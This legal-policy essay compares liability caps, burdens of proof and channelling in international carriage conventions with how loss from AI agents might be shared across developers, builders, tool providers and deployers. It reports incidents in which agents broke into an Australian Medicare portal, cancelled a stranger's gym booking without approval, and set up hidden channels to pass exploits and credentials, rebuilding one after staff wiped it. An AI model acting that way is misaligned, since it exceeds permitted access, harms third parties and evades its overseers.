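# Liability Caps in International Carriage Law as a Model for Harm Caused by AI Agents

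## Shipments, AI agents and conduct that no one else can see

International carriage law is the group of treaties courts use to decide who pays when goods or passengers are harmed on a journey between countries. Sea, air, road and rail have separate treaties, but the bargain in them is much the same. The carrier, meaning the firm that promised the transport, must pay for the harm unless it proves one of a limited set of defences. In exchange, the amount it must pay is capped, whatever the loss. Lawyers and legislators now face a similar question about AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on their own and usually depend on the work of several firms. When an agent does damage, someone has to decide which firm pays and how much, and the firms often know little about what the others did, a problem carriage law has dealt with for more than a century.

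In a typical case, a factory ships industrial pumps in a sealed container. A haulier drives it to a port, where a terminal operator stacks it for a few days and then loads it onto a ship. After the crossing, a railway takes it inland to the buyer, who breaks the seal and finds that a third of the pumps have cracked housings. The haulier did not see the terminal's crane at work, and the ship's crew did not see how the lorry braked. Nobody opened the container on the way, so it is also possible that the factory packed it badly. Each party can truthfully say that the container looked fine when they handed it over. Ordinary fault rules serve the buyer poorly here, because a claimant normally has to show who was careless and how.

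### The parties to a shipment and their treaties

The seller who hands over the pumps is the shipper, and the buyer who receives them is the consignee. TT Club's *Handbook on the Conventions for the International Carriage of Goods* (2024), a guide from a mutual insurer of transport firms, groups both with the owner of the goods and the cargo's insurer as "cargo interests". The insurer is often the one that sues, because it takes over the buyer's rights against the carrier once it has paid the buyer.

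Many firms that sell transport own no lorries or ships. The firm that promises the journey is the contracting carrier, and a firm that performs some or all of it is an actual carrier. A contracting carrier pays its customer for losses that its subcontractors cause, then brings a recourse claim against the subcontractor to recover the money. TT Club warns its members that, under the contract with the subcontractor, they may have to sue in a foreign court, where their prospects are likely to be considerably worse than their customer's prospects against them. The contract may also give them less time to sue or cap the subcontractor's liability below their own.

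A firm can avoid this position if it only arranges the transport as an intermediary. It then owes little more than reasonable skill in choosing the carrier. Courts tell the two roles apart by looking at whose name is on the transport document, whether the firm promised to "undertake" the carriage or to "arrange" it, and, in some countries, whether it charged an all-in price or a commission.

A carriage convention is a treaty that fixes a carrier's liability on international journeys. The table lists the main ones, along with a treaty on the total liability of shipowners.

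| Convention | Mode | Year | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Rules | Sea | 1924 | Yes, since 1931 |
| Hague-Visby Rules | Sea | 1968 | Yes, since 1977 |
| Hamburg Rules | Sea | 1978 | Yes, since 1992 |
| Rotterdam Rules | Sea, with connecting land legs | 2008 | No |
| Warsaw Convention | Air (passengers, baggage, cargo) | 1929 | Yes, since 1933 |
| Montreal Convention | Air (passengers, baggage, cargo) | 1999 | Yes, since 2003 |
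| CMR | Road | 1956 | Yes, since 1961 |
| CIM | Rail | 1999 (current text) | Yes, since 2006 |
| LLMC | Sea (a shipowner's total liability) | 1976 | Yes, since 1986 |

Some states never joined the newer treaties, so rules from the 1920s still govern some journeys. The Rotterdam Rules need twenty ratifications to take effect and have stayed well short of that. Where a convention applies, it overrides any conflicting clause in the carrier's terms. Unlike the others, the LLMC (the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims) caps the total payable for all claims from a single incident, and the claimants share that amount. The container of pumps may be covered by two or three of these regimes on one trip, and possibly by none during its days at the terminal.

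### AI agents and the firms behind them

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions independently, with limited human oversight. A chatbot might recommend a clinic and leave the user to book it, whereas an agent makes the booking. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, identify three features: the user sets the goal and the software works out the steps; the software can use tools and other AI systems; and it acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. People therefore keep control of the goal but give up much of their control over how it is achieved, and most of the problems arise from this loss of control.

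An agent usually involves four kinds of firm, which together form an agent chain. The model developer trains the underlying language model. The agent builder adds standing instructions, memory and permissions so that the model can do a particular job. The tool provider supplies a service that the agent uses, such as a calendar or a payment system. The deployer uses the finished agent in its own business or service. One company can fill several of these roles. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, but this report uses it in a sense closer to that of the European Union's AI Act. An outsider is a person who is harmed by the agent and has no contract with anyone in the chain.

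What each firm can observe depends on who hosts what, but the usual pattern is roughly as follows, where a "tool call" is a request that the agent sends to another program.

| Firm | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, its own test results, and the prompts that reach the model if it hosts the model itself | The deployer's promises to customers, and what a tool did after a call |
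| Agent builder | The standing instructions, and step-by-step logs if it runs the software | The model's training, and the inner workings of the tools |
| Tool provider | Each call that arrives and the answer that went back | The prompt and the purpose behind the call |
| Deployer | The customer's request, the result, and whatever logs its suppliers share | The model's training, and weaknesses that its suppliers have kept to themselves |

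Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has complete information. They give three reasons why the business at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way the parts interact, and so show up only once the agent is in use. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that agents widen existing gaps in knowledge between these firms.

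One experiment suggests how little a developer's own trials may reveal. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an agent run a vending machine in its offices. The first attempt lost money. Newer models and better oversight tools improved the results substantially, but when the same system went to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still difficult to predict how an agent will behave at a customer's site from how it behaves at the developer's. This has less to do with the quality of the model than with the different people and temptations at each site.

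The comparison with a sealed box is stronger for why an agent acted than for what it did. Software can record every step, which a container from the 1970s could not, so investigators with good logs may be able to reconstruct an agent's actions to the second. But a log may show that an agent sent a cancellation request at 2.14 in the morning without showing whether the model misread a message or the builder had written an ambiguous instruction. Asking the model does not settle the matter because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that has no necessary connection with the truth.

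The same paper contains an argument against the whole approach of carriage law. Reed and colleagues write that regulators who put the full burden on one party make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Carriage conventions routinely do this to the contracting carrier. But Reed and colleagues are writing about regulatory duties, and a firm that breaches one usually cannot shift the blame to someone else. A firm that pays compensation can at least try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, or build the expected cost into its prices. The argument is therefore weaker for compensation than for regulation, though how much weaker depends on whether firms can recover the money in practice.

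### Two incidents in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to the company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the episode occurred during internal training and evaluation.

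The direct harm was slight. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government found that the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The delay is more instructive. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message the following afternoon. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

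OpenAI had trained the model and was running the agent itself, so it held most of the evidence, yet it still took weeks to find the breach. Australian agencies had not detected the breach. A record is of little use to a victim until somebody reads it and tells the victim what it contains, and the firm that holds the record may have reasons to delay.

A smaller case, involving more parties, became public in August 2026. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him a place in a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes far earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to a news report that the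 security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations, tried this on the person in first place, and reported that "it actually went through". The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It treats the case as an example of software that meets its goal in a way the user did not intend (ASD, 2026).

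The published story appears to rest on Andrew's account and the agent's own messages, and some readers of Schneier's blog doubted it because of where Andrew works. If events went as he described, at least four parties could be to blame: Anthropic, which trained the model; OpenClaw's developers, who wrote the program around it; the supplier of the booking software, which let any user cancel anyone's reservation; and Andrew, who asked a loosely worded question of a system that could act on it. Andrew could read the agent's report of its actions within minutes, but the report does not settle how a court should weigh the responsibility of these four. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists similar candidates for agents in general and adds the cloud provider that hosts the model.

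### A clinic-booking agent and a loss of €400,000

Neither incident left a large bill to divide, so an invented case is more useful for the sums. A company, the deployer, runs a booking service for clinics. Its agent answers patients, moves appointments and fills gaps in the diary. The deployer gets the agent from an agent builder, which built it on a model developer's language model. The agent reads and changes the clinics' diaries through a tool provider's calendar interface. Of every €100 that customers pay for the service, the deployer keeps €50, the agent builder gets €25, the model developer €20 and the tool provider €5.

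Over one weekend the agent cancels a large number of valid appointments, causing a loss of €400,000. The logs contain the cancellation requests it sent, but nobody can tell from the available records which component failed. The model may have misread a message, the builder's instructions may have been unclear, the calendar interface may have returned old data, or the deployer may have given the agent wider permissions than it needed. Carriage lawyers use the term "unlocalised loss" for a loss that nobody can trace to one stage or party.

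The deployer looks like a contracting carrier because it sells finished bookings in its own name at an all-in price. The firms behind it resemble the haulier, the ship and the railway. These firms also earn different amounts from the service. The deployer keeps €50 of every €100 customers pay, so it earns €400,000 once they have paid €800,000. The tool provider keeps €5, so customers must pay €8 million before it earns the same amount. A rule that left the whole loss with the tool provider could take years of its income from the service, even if it had done nothing wrong.

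The comparison with shipping has two weak points, and both bear on whether a cap would be fair or affordable. The first is that a cap on carriage claims is usually part of a contract, while AI agents regularly affect people who have made no deal with anyone in the chain. A shipper chooses a carrier, agrees a price that reflects the cap and can insure the goods. The consignee usually becomes a party to the same contract. Someone without a contract can sue for negligence, but according to TT Club, they must have owned or possessed the goods and suffered physical loss, not just financial loss. The Australian government had no part in OpenAI's training run, and the stranger on the gym's waitlist had agreed to nothing with Anthropic or with Andrew. In the invented case, a patient who loses a day's wages over a cancelled appointment may have a contract with the clinic but has none with the four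 firms. It is hard to see why that patient should accept a cap that others negotiated. The difference from shipping is one of degree, though, because maritime law sometimes caps outsiders' claims too. The LLMC's ceiling can apply, for example, to the owner of a pier that a ship has rammed.

The other weak point is that ships mostly fail separately, while copies of one AI model share their faults. A storm or a war can damage several ships at once, but a cracked hull in one does not affect the others. Suppose that 1,000 businesses each run an agent with a 1% chance per year of causing a €400,000 loss. Whether or not the failures are connected, the expected total is ten losses, or €4 million, a year. If the failures are independent, more than twenty will occur in fewer than two years out of a thousand, so an insurer can plan for the losses. If all the agents share one fault and fail together,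 there will be no losses in 99 years out of 100 and €400 million in losses in the other year. A fund that could easily pay for the independent failures would go bankrupt in that year.

Faults can also spread after release. OpenAI has disclosed that agents in its testing systems found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to pass on exploits and credentials, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When staff unknowingly wiped the messages, the agents set up another channel within two days.

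A fault shared by many AI agents has a closer parallel in aviation than in shipping. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, after the same flight-control software had repeatedly pushed their noses down, and regulators grounded the type worldwide. Airlines were then flying fewer than 400 of these aircraft. Many thousands of businesses can be using a popular language model at once, and a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day.

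## Presumed liability: who must prove what happened

The buyer of the cracked pumps cannot show who cracked them, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail. In such a claim the buyer has the burden of proof, which is the task of persuading the court, and loses if the judge cannot decide what happened. The carriage conventions put most of this burden on the carrier, an arrangement known as presumed liability.

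The buyer must first show that the pumps were sound when the carrier received them and damaged when it delivered them. The transport document, on which the carrier notes the apparent condition of the goods, is usually enough to prove the first point, and an inspection on arrival the second. The carrier must then prove that it took proper care, or that the damage had a cause for which the convention excuses it, such as bad packing by the shipper. If it can prove neither, the buyer wins without having to show what caused the damage. If the carrier does offer such proof, the buyer may respond with evidence that the packing was good or that the carrier's carelessness played a part.

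### Sea, road and air compared

For carriage by sea, the relevant provisions are Articles III and IV of the Hague-Visby Rules, which are close to the original Hague text. Article III requires the carrier to use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy and to load, carry and discharge the goods "properly and carefully". Article IV lists seventeen causes of loss for which the carrier is not liable, from storms and wars to strikes and poor packing. The last covers any other cause that arose without fault by the carrier or its staff, and the carrier must prove that there was no fault.

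The CMR, the road convention, has a stricter general rule but more lenient exceptions. Under Article 17, the carrier is liable for damage between collection and delivery unless it proves that the claimant was to blame, that the goods had an inherent defect, or that the cause was something it could not avoid and whose consequences it could not prevent. English courts read this last defence as requiring more than reasonable care, but not every conceivable precaution. The carrier can never rely on a defect in the lorry as a defence. Article 17 also lists special risks, among them poor packing, loading by the sender, and goods that easily rust, rot or break. For these, Article 18 requires the carrier to show only that the damage could have come from the special risk. The court then presumes that it did unless the claimant proves otherwise.

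Article 18 of the Montreal Convention gives air cargo carriers four defences, and reasonable care is not among them: an inherent defect in the goods, bad packing by someone else, war, and acts of public authorities at the border. An injured passenger must prove under Article 17 that an accident on board or during boarding or disembarking caused the injury. Under Article 21, the airline must then pay damages of up to 151,880 Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or a little over $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. It can avoid liability for damages above that amount by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame.

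| Rule | What the claimant shows | What the carrier must prove to avoid paying | Who loses if the cause stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness that caused the loss | Nothing at first | Claimant |
| Hague-Visby | Goods sound when loaded, damaged when discharged | Proper care, or a listed cause | Carrier |
| CMR, general defences | Goods sound on collection, damaged on delivery | A listed cause or an unavoidable event | Carrier |
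| CMR, special risks | The same | That the special risk could have caused the damage | Claimant |
| Montreal, cargo | Damage from an event during the air carriage | One of four listed causes | Carrier |
| Montreal, passengers, up to the threshold | An accident that caused the injury | Only the passenger's own fault counts | Carrier |
| Montreal, passengers, above the threshold | The same | No negligence, or a third party's sole fault | Carrier |

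### Wet coffee and missing paperwork

The Hague-Visby entry in the table was in doubt in England until 2018, when the Supreme Court decided a case about water-damaged coffee. In early 2012 the shipping line CSAV carried nine consignments of Colombian coffee beans to northern Germany in twenty unventilated containers. Coffee beans give off moisture. On a voyage from a warm climate to a cold one, the moisture condenses on the container roof and drips onto the bags, so carriers line the containers with absorbent Kraft paper. CSAV's contractors lined and loaded the containers. Eighteen of the twenty arrived with water-damaged bags.

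The trial judgment, *Volcafe Ltd & Ors v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA* (Donaldson, 2015), put the claims at about $87,000, which the parties later agreed to treat as $62,500. The real opponents were the cargo's insurers and CSAV's P&I club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. They fought the case as if ten times that sum were at stake because of its implications for other claims.

CSAV argued that no paper lining could have kept the coffee dry. The cargo owners used a computer model to argue that condensation had come in short bursts, which good paper could have absorbed. Donaldson rejected the model and largely accepted the physics of CSAV's expert, but the cargo owners still won. The expert had not said how long different weights of paper would take to become saturated, so he could not show that every lining would have failed before the journey ended. CSAV also could not say how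 heavy its own paper was or why it had chosen it. It claimed to have used two layers and had packing lists marked "doble". However, it produced no invoices charging the shippers for a second layer, and the photographs looked to the judge like single sheets with an overlap.

Donaldson reached this result by treating the damage as grounds for inferring carelessness, which CSAV then needed evidence to rebut. This did not put the full legal burden on the carrier. A defendant can defeat an inference by raising enough doubt, but one that bears the legal burden must persuade the judge that it was not at fault.

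The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2016. It found from the photographs and paperwork that CSAV had used two layers, which it took to be normal industry practice. It also held that once a carrier shows that a cargo is naturally prone to deteriorate, the owner must prove that the carrier's negligence allowed the deterioration.

The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial result in *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA*, with Lord Sumption (2018) giving the judgment. He held that the carrier has the legal burden throughout. It must show either that it took reasonable care or that a listed cause was responsible, in which case it must also disprove negligence. He argued convincingly that the coffee's natural moisture excuses the carrier only if reasonable care could not have prevented the damage. The state of the cargo and the care of the carrier are therefore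 one question, and it makes no sense to split the burden of proof between the parties. Sumption also found that the Court of Appeal had no good reason to replace the trial judge's findings of fact. Because the weight of the paper was unknown, CSAV had failed to prove that it lined the containers properly.

The rule exists because the carrier has the goods, and it may be, as Sumption puts it, "difficult or impossible for anyone else to account for" what happened to them. The principle goes back to a Roman edict on seamen, innkeepers and stable-keepers, and versions of it survive in French and Scots law. Courts in several civil-law countries, including France and Germany, go further than the English courts and treat the damage itself as a breach unless the carrier proves a listed cause. The rule also gives carriers good reason to keep records, since they can expect to have to explain what happened.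 CSAV could easily have noted the weight of its paper, while a coffee importer in Bremen had no way to find it out.

### Grapes damaged at an unknown stage

An earlier English case shows how much depends on the exact wording. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Exportadora Valle de Colina SA v AP Moller-Maersk A/S* (2010) summarises a dispute over Chilean grapes that arrived damaged in northern Europe. The refrigerated containers had lost power at times on the way, and nobody knew at which stage the damage had occurred. Maersk's contract had a clause for this situation that listed excluded causes, including bad packing, bad stowage and the nature of the goods.

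The clause resembled Article 18 of the CMR, and the judge read it the same way. Maersk had to prove only that one of the excluded causes was a plausible explanation, not that it was the most likely one. The shippers could then try to prove that it was not the cause, but this is hard with fruit that has crossed an ocean in a closed container. If the evidence leaves a judge unable to choose between weak packing and a power failure, the carrier pays under the rule in *Volcafe* but not under Maersk's clause. *Volcafe* concerned the Hague Rules, so it does not directly affect clauses of this kind.

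The conventions have separate rules for how several carriers should share a loss when nobody can establish where it happened.

### How carriers escape the presumption

The presumption applies only if the buyer proves that the goods were sound at the start, and sealed containers make this difficult. When a factory packs and seals the container itself, the carrier sees only the outside, so the transport document typically records one container "said to contain" 400 pumps. This is evidence that the container was in good condition, but hardly evidence about the pumps. The buyer has to prove their condition with factory inspections, loading photographs, weights and an unbroken seal. If the factory kept poor records, the claim may fail even if a crane dropped the container. The coffee owners avoided this problem because CSAV had packed the containers itself. *The impact of containerisation on carrier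 liability* (Yilmaz, 2025) includes "said to contain" clauses among the difficulties of proof that containers have created. According to the paper, most damage in container transport now comes from problems with the containers themselves, including how people pack and handle them, which the drafters of the 1924 rules could not have had in mind.

Missing records can therefore hurt either side. If the carrier has lost them, it will probably lose the case, as CSAV did. If nobody recorded the condition of the goods at the start, the carrier may never have to explain the damage.

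The lists of defences are a further weakness. Sumption calls the one in the Hague Rules "notoriously unsatisfactory", because its drafters assembled it from old contract terms, common-law exceptions and national statutes without a unifying principle. The oddest defence excuses the carrier for its own crew's negligence in navigating or managing the ship. In an 1894 case, a ship ran onto a reef in Cardigan Bay and seawater ruined the cargo. The carrier's lawyer declined to call evidence on how the ship had got there, and the carrier won on appeal. Sumption rejected the reasoning of that decision but noted that the carrier would still win today if the ship had been seaworthy when it set out, because the navigation defence would apply. The Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules drop this defence, and a 1955 amendment to air law removed a similar one for pilot error in cargo and baggage claims.

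A law on AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. Most of the harm agents do could fit a defence for "unforeseeable model output", though the defence might sound reasonable to a legislature that did not want to punish firms for bad luck. A CMR-style rule for "unclear instructions from the user" would be nearly as damaging. In the Australian gym case, the user's loose wording was a plausible cause of the cancelled reservation, and loose wording will be a plausible cause in many other cases, because people give agents goals rather than detailed orders.

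### The clinic example under a carriage rule

For the €400,000 loss, the clinics would first have to show that the appointments were in the diary on Friday evening and had gone by Monday, although no patient had asked to cancel. The deployer would then have to prove that it took proper care. Its logs of the cancellation requests would not help much, since they are evidence that its agent did the damage. It could offer, for instance, tests of how the agent handled ambiguous messages, or a limit on cancellations per hour and a reason for setting the limit where it did.

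This standard could be demanding. Donaldson held that CSAV needed "a rational, adequate and reliable basis" for thinking that its lining would work, and that general industry practice would not have been enough without some calculation or trial to support it. The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether industry practice alone would have been enough. Businesses have only recently started using agents, so a deployer could often point to what its competitors do but have no proof that it works.

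The justification for the rule also fits the deployer less well than it fits a shipping line. CSAV had hired the people who lined the containers and could ask them what they had used. The deployer has the diary in its care, but the model developer and the tool provider hold much of the evidence about what went wrong. A contracting carrier that never saw its haulier's driving has a similar problem, but can protect itself by writing inspection and record-keeping duties into the subcontract. A deployer could do the same if it had the bargaining power, but a small booking company that buys from one of the largest AI developers probably has very little.

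### Disclosure and presumptions in European product law

European legislators have dealt with the same lack of evidence differently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the law on defective products and makes software a product. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Liability does not depend on fault, but Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. The Directive also helps the claimant prove these things.

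Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of logs. Defendants can ask for evidence from claimants in the same way.

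Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. In technically complex cases, if the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

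The Directive would do little for the clinics, even though an agent that cancels hundreds of valid appointments looks like an obvious malfunction. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, or the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. A patient who lost a day's wages would get nothing under these rules. One whose infection worsened because the agent had cancelled her treatment might recover damages, with no cap, if the court accepted that a booking system can be defective in the Directive's sense, which is about safety.

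The two systems also differ in how they treat a firm that kept no records. The disclosure duty in the European Union's Directive covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never logged its agent's actions has nothing to disclose, and it is not clear that a court could hold the missing logs against it under this duty. The claimant would have to rely on the other presumptions. Under the rule in *Volcafe*, the company would have to pay because it could not explain the loss. The carriage rule seems better designed on this point because it gives firms a stronger reason to keep logs.

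The Directive does not apply directly, so each member state has to pass its own law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026) lists three countries that had finished as of August 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament still had no government bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

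National rules on evidence will also vary. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft covers only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusal. Reed Smith says Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive.

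### Whether negligence law already copes

Some lawyers doubt that AI agents require a new system of proof. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that scholars have exaggerated how disruptive the technology is. He thinks that AI mostly resembles products courts already deal with, and that its opacity and complexity call for targeted changes to tort law rather than an overhaul. He compares causation in AI cases to causation in medical negligence, where judges have long had to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. He also suggests that courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect under existing doctrine.

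The coffee trial gives this argument some support. Donaldson relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which is a general doctrine, not a special rule for carriers. It lets a court infer negligence from the accident when only the defendant can know what happened. A judge could reason the same way about an agent that wipes a clinic's diary.

But the doctrine works best when one defendant was in control. CSAV had promised the whole journey and packed the containers itself. In the clinic example, four firms contributed to the result, and a court could not infer from the accident alone which of them was careless. The medical comparison is limited in a similar way, because patients usually know which hospital treated them, and the hospital keeps the notes. Negligence law may well handle agents that a single company builds and runs. For longer chains of companies, courts would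 need something closer to the carriage rule, under which one firm is liable for the whole journey.

### "Sound on handover" for a diary, a model or a tool

Such a rule would need an equivalent of the clean transport document, which the customer could find fairly easily. The clinic entrusts its diary to the deployer. A time-stamped copy from before the agent started work would show that the diary was sound, and a second copy made afterwards would show the damage. Comparing the two would be cheaper and more exact than inspecting cargo, provided that the clinic or a neutral party keeps the copies.

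"Sound" is much harder to define when one firm in the chain supplies a model to another. The builder receives exactly what the developer sent, and the trouble comes from how the model behaves in a particular job. Carriage law is useful here because judges assess a cargo's fitness against the journey in the contract. In a case that Sumption discusses, fish spoiled in an unrefrigerated hold. The contract had not provided for refrigeration, so the fish were legally unfit for that voyage and the carrier was not to blame. Similarly, a model may be sound for drafting letters but not for deleting appointments. A handover record would have to list the exact version, the tasks the developer tested it on, the error rates found and the known weaknesses.

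Even an accurate record of this kind can miss a serious fault. If a model misreads one message in 2,000, a test with 500 messages would find no errors about 78% of the time, yet an agent that handled 10,000 messages would make five mistakes on average. The deployer also usually has to take the developer's word for the test results, so its position is much like that of a carrier with a sealed container "said to contain" sound pumps.

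A tool is easier to check. The calendar provider can log each request and the answer it returned, then compare the answer with what the diary contained at that moment. If every answer from the weekend matches, the provider has good evidence that it did not give the agent old data.

Product law also considers whether the product was sound at handover, but there proof of soundness helps the defendant. Under Article 11 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is not available when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its own model and can change it quickly would therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that the model was sound when released.

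## Channelling: whom the injured party can sue

Even a developer with no defence pays nothing if the injured party cannot sue it. The clinics whose appointments were cancelled over the weekend have a contract with the deployer but not with the three firms behind it. Carriage law establishes in advance which firms such a claimant can sue. Some conventions make several firms liable, while others use channelling, which directs all claims to one party and shields some or all of the others.

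### Three ways to choose the defendant

The simplest rule makes the contracting carrier liable for harm caused by anyone it uses. The owners of the wet coffee could sue CSAV without knowing which contractors had lined its containers. But the Hague Rules do not cover claims against the contractors themselves. An owner who wants more than the carrier's cap can therefore try suing a contractor for negligence, and courts dealt with such suits for half a century.

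The Montreal Convention (FCDO, 2004) makes the airline that operates a flight, the "actual carrier", liable as well as the airline that sold the ticket. Suppose a traveller buys a ticket from one airline and flies on a partner's aircraft. Under Article 40, the seller is liable for the whole journey and the partner for the flight it operates. Article 45 lets the traveller sue either or both, and an airline that is sued alone can bring the other into the case. Under Article 44, the traveller's total compensation cannot exceed the highest amount that a court could award against either airline, and neither airline pays more than its own limit. A seller's promise of a higher limit than the treaty requires binds the partner only if the partner agrees to it.

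Article 48 leaves the airlines to settle between themselves who finally bears the loss. They may have longer to do so than the traveller has to sue. *Air Carrier Liability Regimes* (2023), a comparison of the air conventions by the law firm Benesch, reports that courts have not applied the treaty's two-year time limit to claims for contribution or indemnity.

If a law on AI agents copied Article 44 and capped the deployer's liability at €300,000 and the model developer's at €200,000, the clinics could not add the two caps together to cover their €400,000 loss. They would recover at most €300,000, of which the developer would owe no more than €200,000. The deployer would also be the only safe defendant. An actual carrier is liable only for the part of the journey it performed, so the clinics would have trouble holding the developer liable when nobody knows which component of the agent failed.

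A third design, used in the 1992 convention on liability for oil spills from tankers, leaves the victim with one defendant. The convention is reprinted in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). The ship's registered owner is strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, up to a cap that depends on the ship's tonnage. Article III(4) bars claims for pollution damage, under the convention or any other law, against the crew, the pilot, salvors, people taking preventive measures, and any charterer, manager or operator of the ship. The only exception is for a person who meant to cause the damage, or who acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result. The owner keeps its right of recourse against others.

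| Design | Example | Whom the victim can sue | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting carrier answers for all | Hague Rules | The carrier, and perhaps its contractors under ordinary law | The cap covers only the carrier |
| Actual carrier answers too | Montreal Convention | Either carrier or both | One combined ceiling |
| One party answers alone | 1992 oil pollution convention | The shipowner or its insurer | The owner's cap, with further money from an international fund |

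### How subcontractors came to share the cap

In July 1952 Rose Adler, a passenger on the P&O liner *Himalaya*, was hurt because of a badly secured gangway. Her ticket exempted the company from all liability, including for its employees' negligence. Her lawyers thought this wording protected P&O, so they sued the ship's master and boatswain instead, the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported in 1954. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim in *Adler v Dickson*. The court reasoned that a passenger who gives up her claim against the company has not given up her claim against the person who harmed her, according to the text reproduced by the maritime website Fortunes de Mer. Employers often pay damages on behalf of their staff, so a claimant could get round the company's exemption by suing its employees.

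Cargo owners tried the same approach against stevedores, the firms that load and unload ships. Scruttons, a London stevedore, dropped a drum of silicone liquid that had arrived from New York. The damage was about £593, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries. The shipping line's contract capped the line's liability at $500, then about £179. Scruttons admitted negligence but asked for the same cap. Both sides treated the dispute as a test case.

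In *Scruttons v Midland Silicones Ltd* (1961), the House of Lords held that the stevedores could not rely on the cap because they were not a party to the contract that contained it. Viscount Simonds thought that only Parliament could change so basic a rule. Lord Denning, who had sided with Mrs Adler seven years earlier, dissented in favour of the stevedores. *Upholding Contractual Intentions*, a study of his dissent, argues that English contract law would have developed very differently if the majority had agreed with him.

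Lord Reid agreed with the majority but explained how a better contract might protect the stevedore. It would have to show that the parties intended this protection and that the carrier was also contracting on the stevedore's behalf. The carrier would need the stevedore's authority to do so, and the stevedore would have to give something in return. Shipping lines drafted clauses to meet these conditions, and lawyers named them Himalaya clauses after Mrs Adler's ship.

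The Privy Council considered one such clause in *New Zealand Shipping Co. Ltd. v. A. M. Satterthwaite & Co. Ltd* (1974), usually known as *The Eurymedon* after the ship. A stevedore had damaged a drilling machine, and the cargo owner sued more than a year later. The contract set a one-year time limit for claims against the carrier and its contractors, but the court had to identify what the stevedore had given in return for this protection. The majority treated the clause as an offer by the shipper to anyone who unloaded the machine, and held that the stevedore had accepted the offer by starting work.

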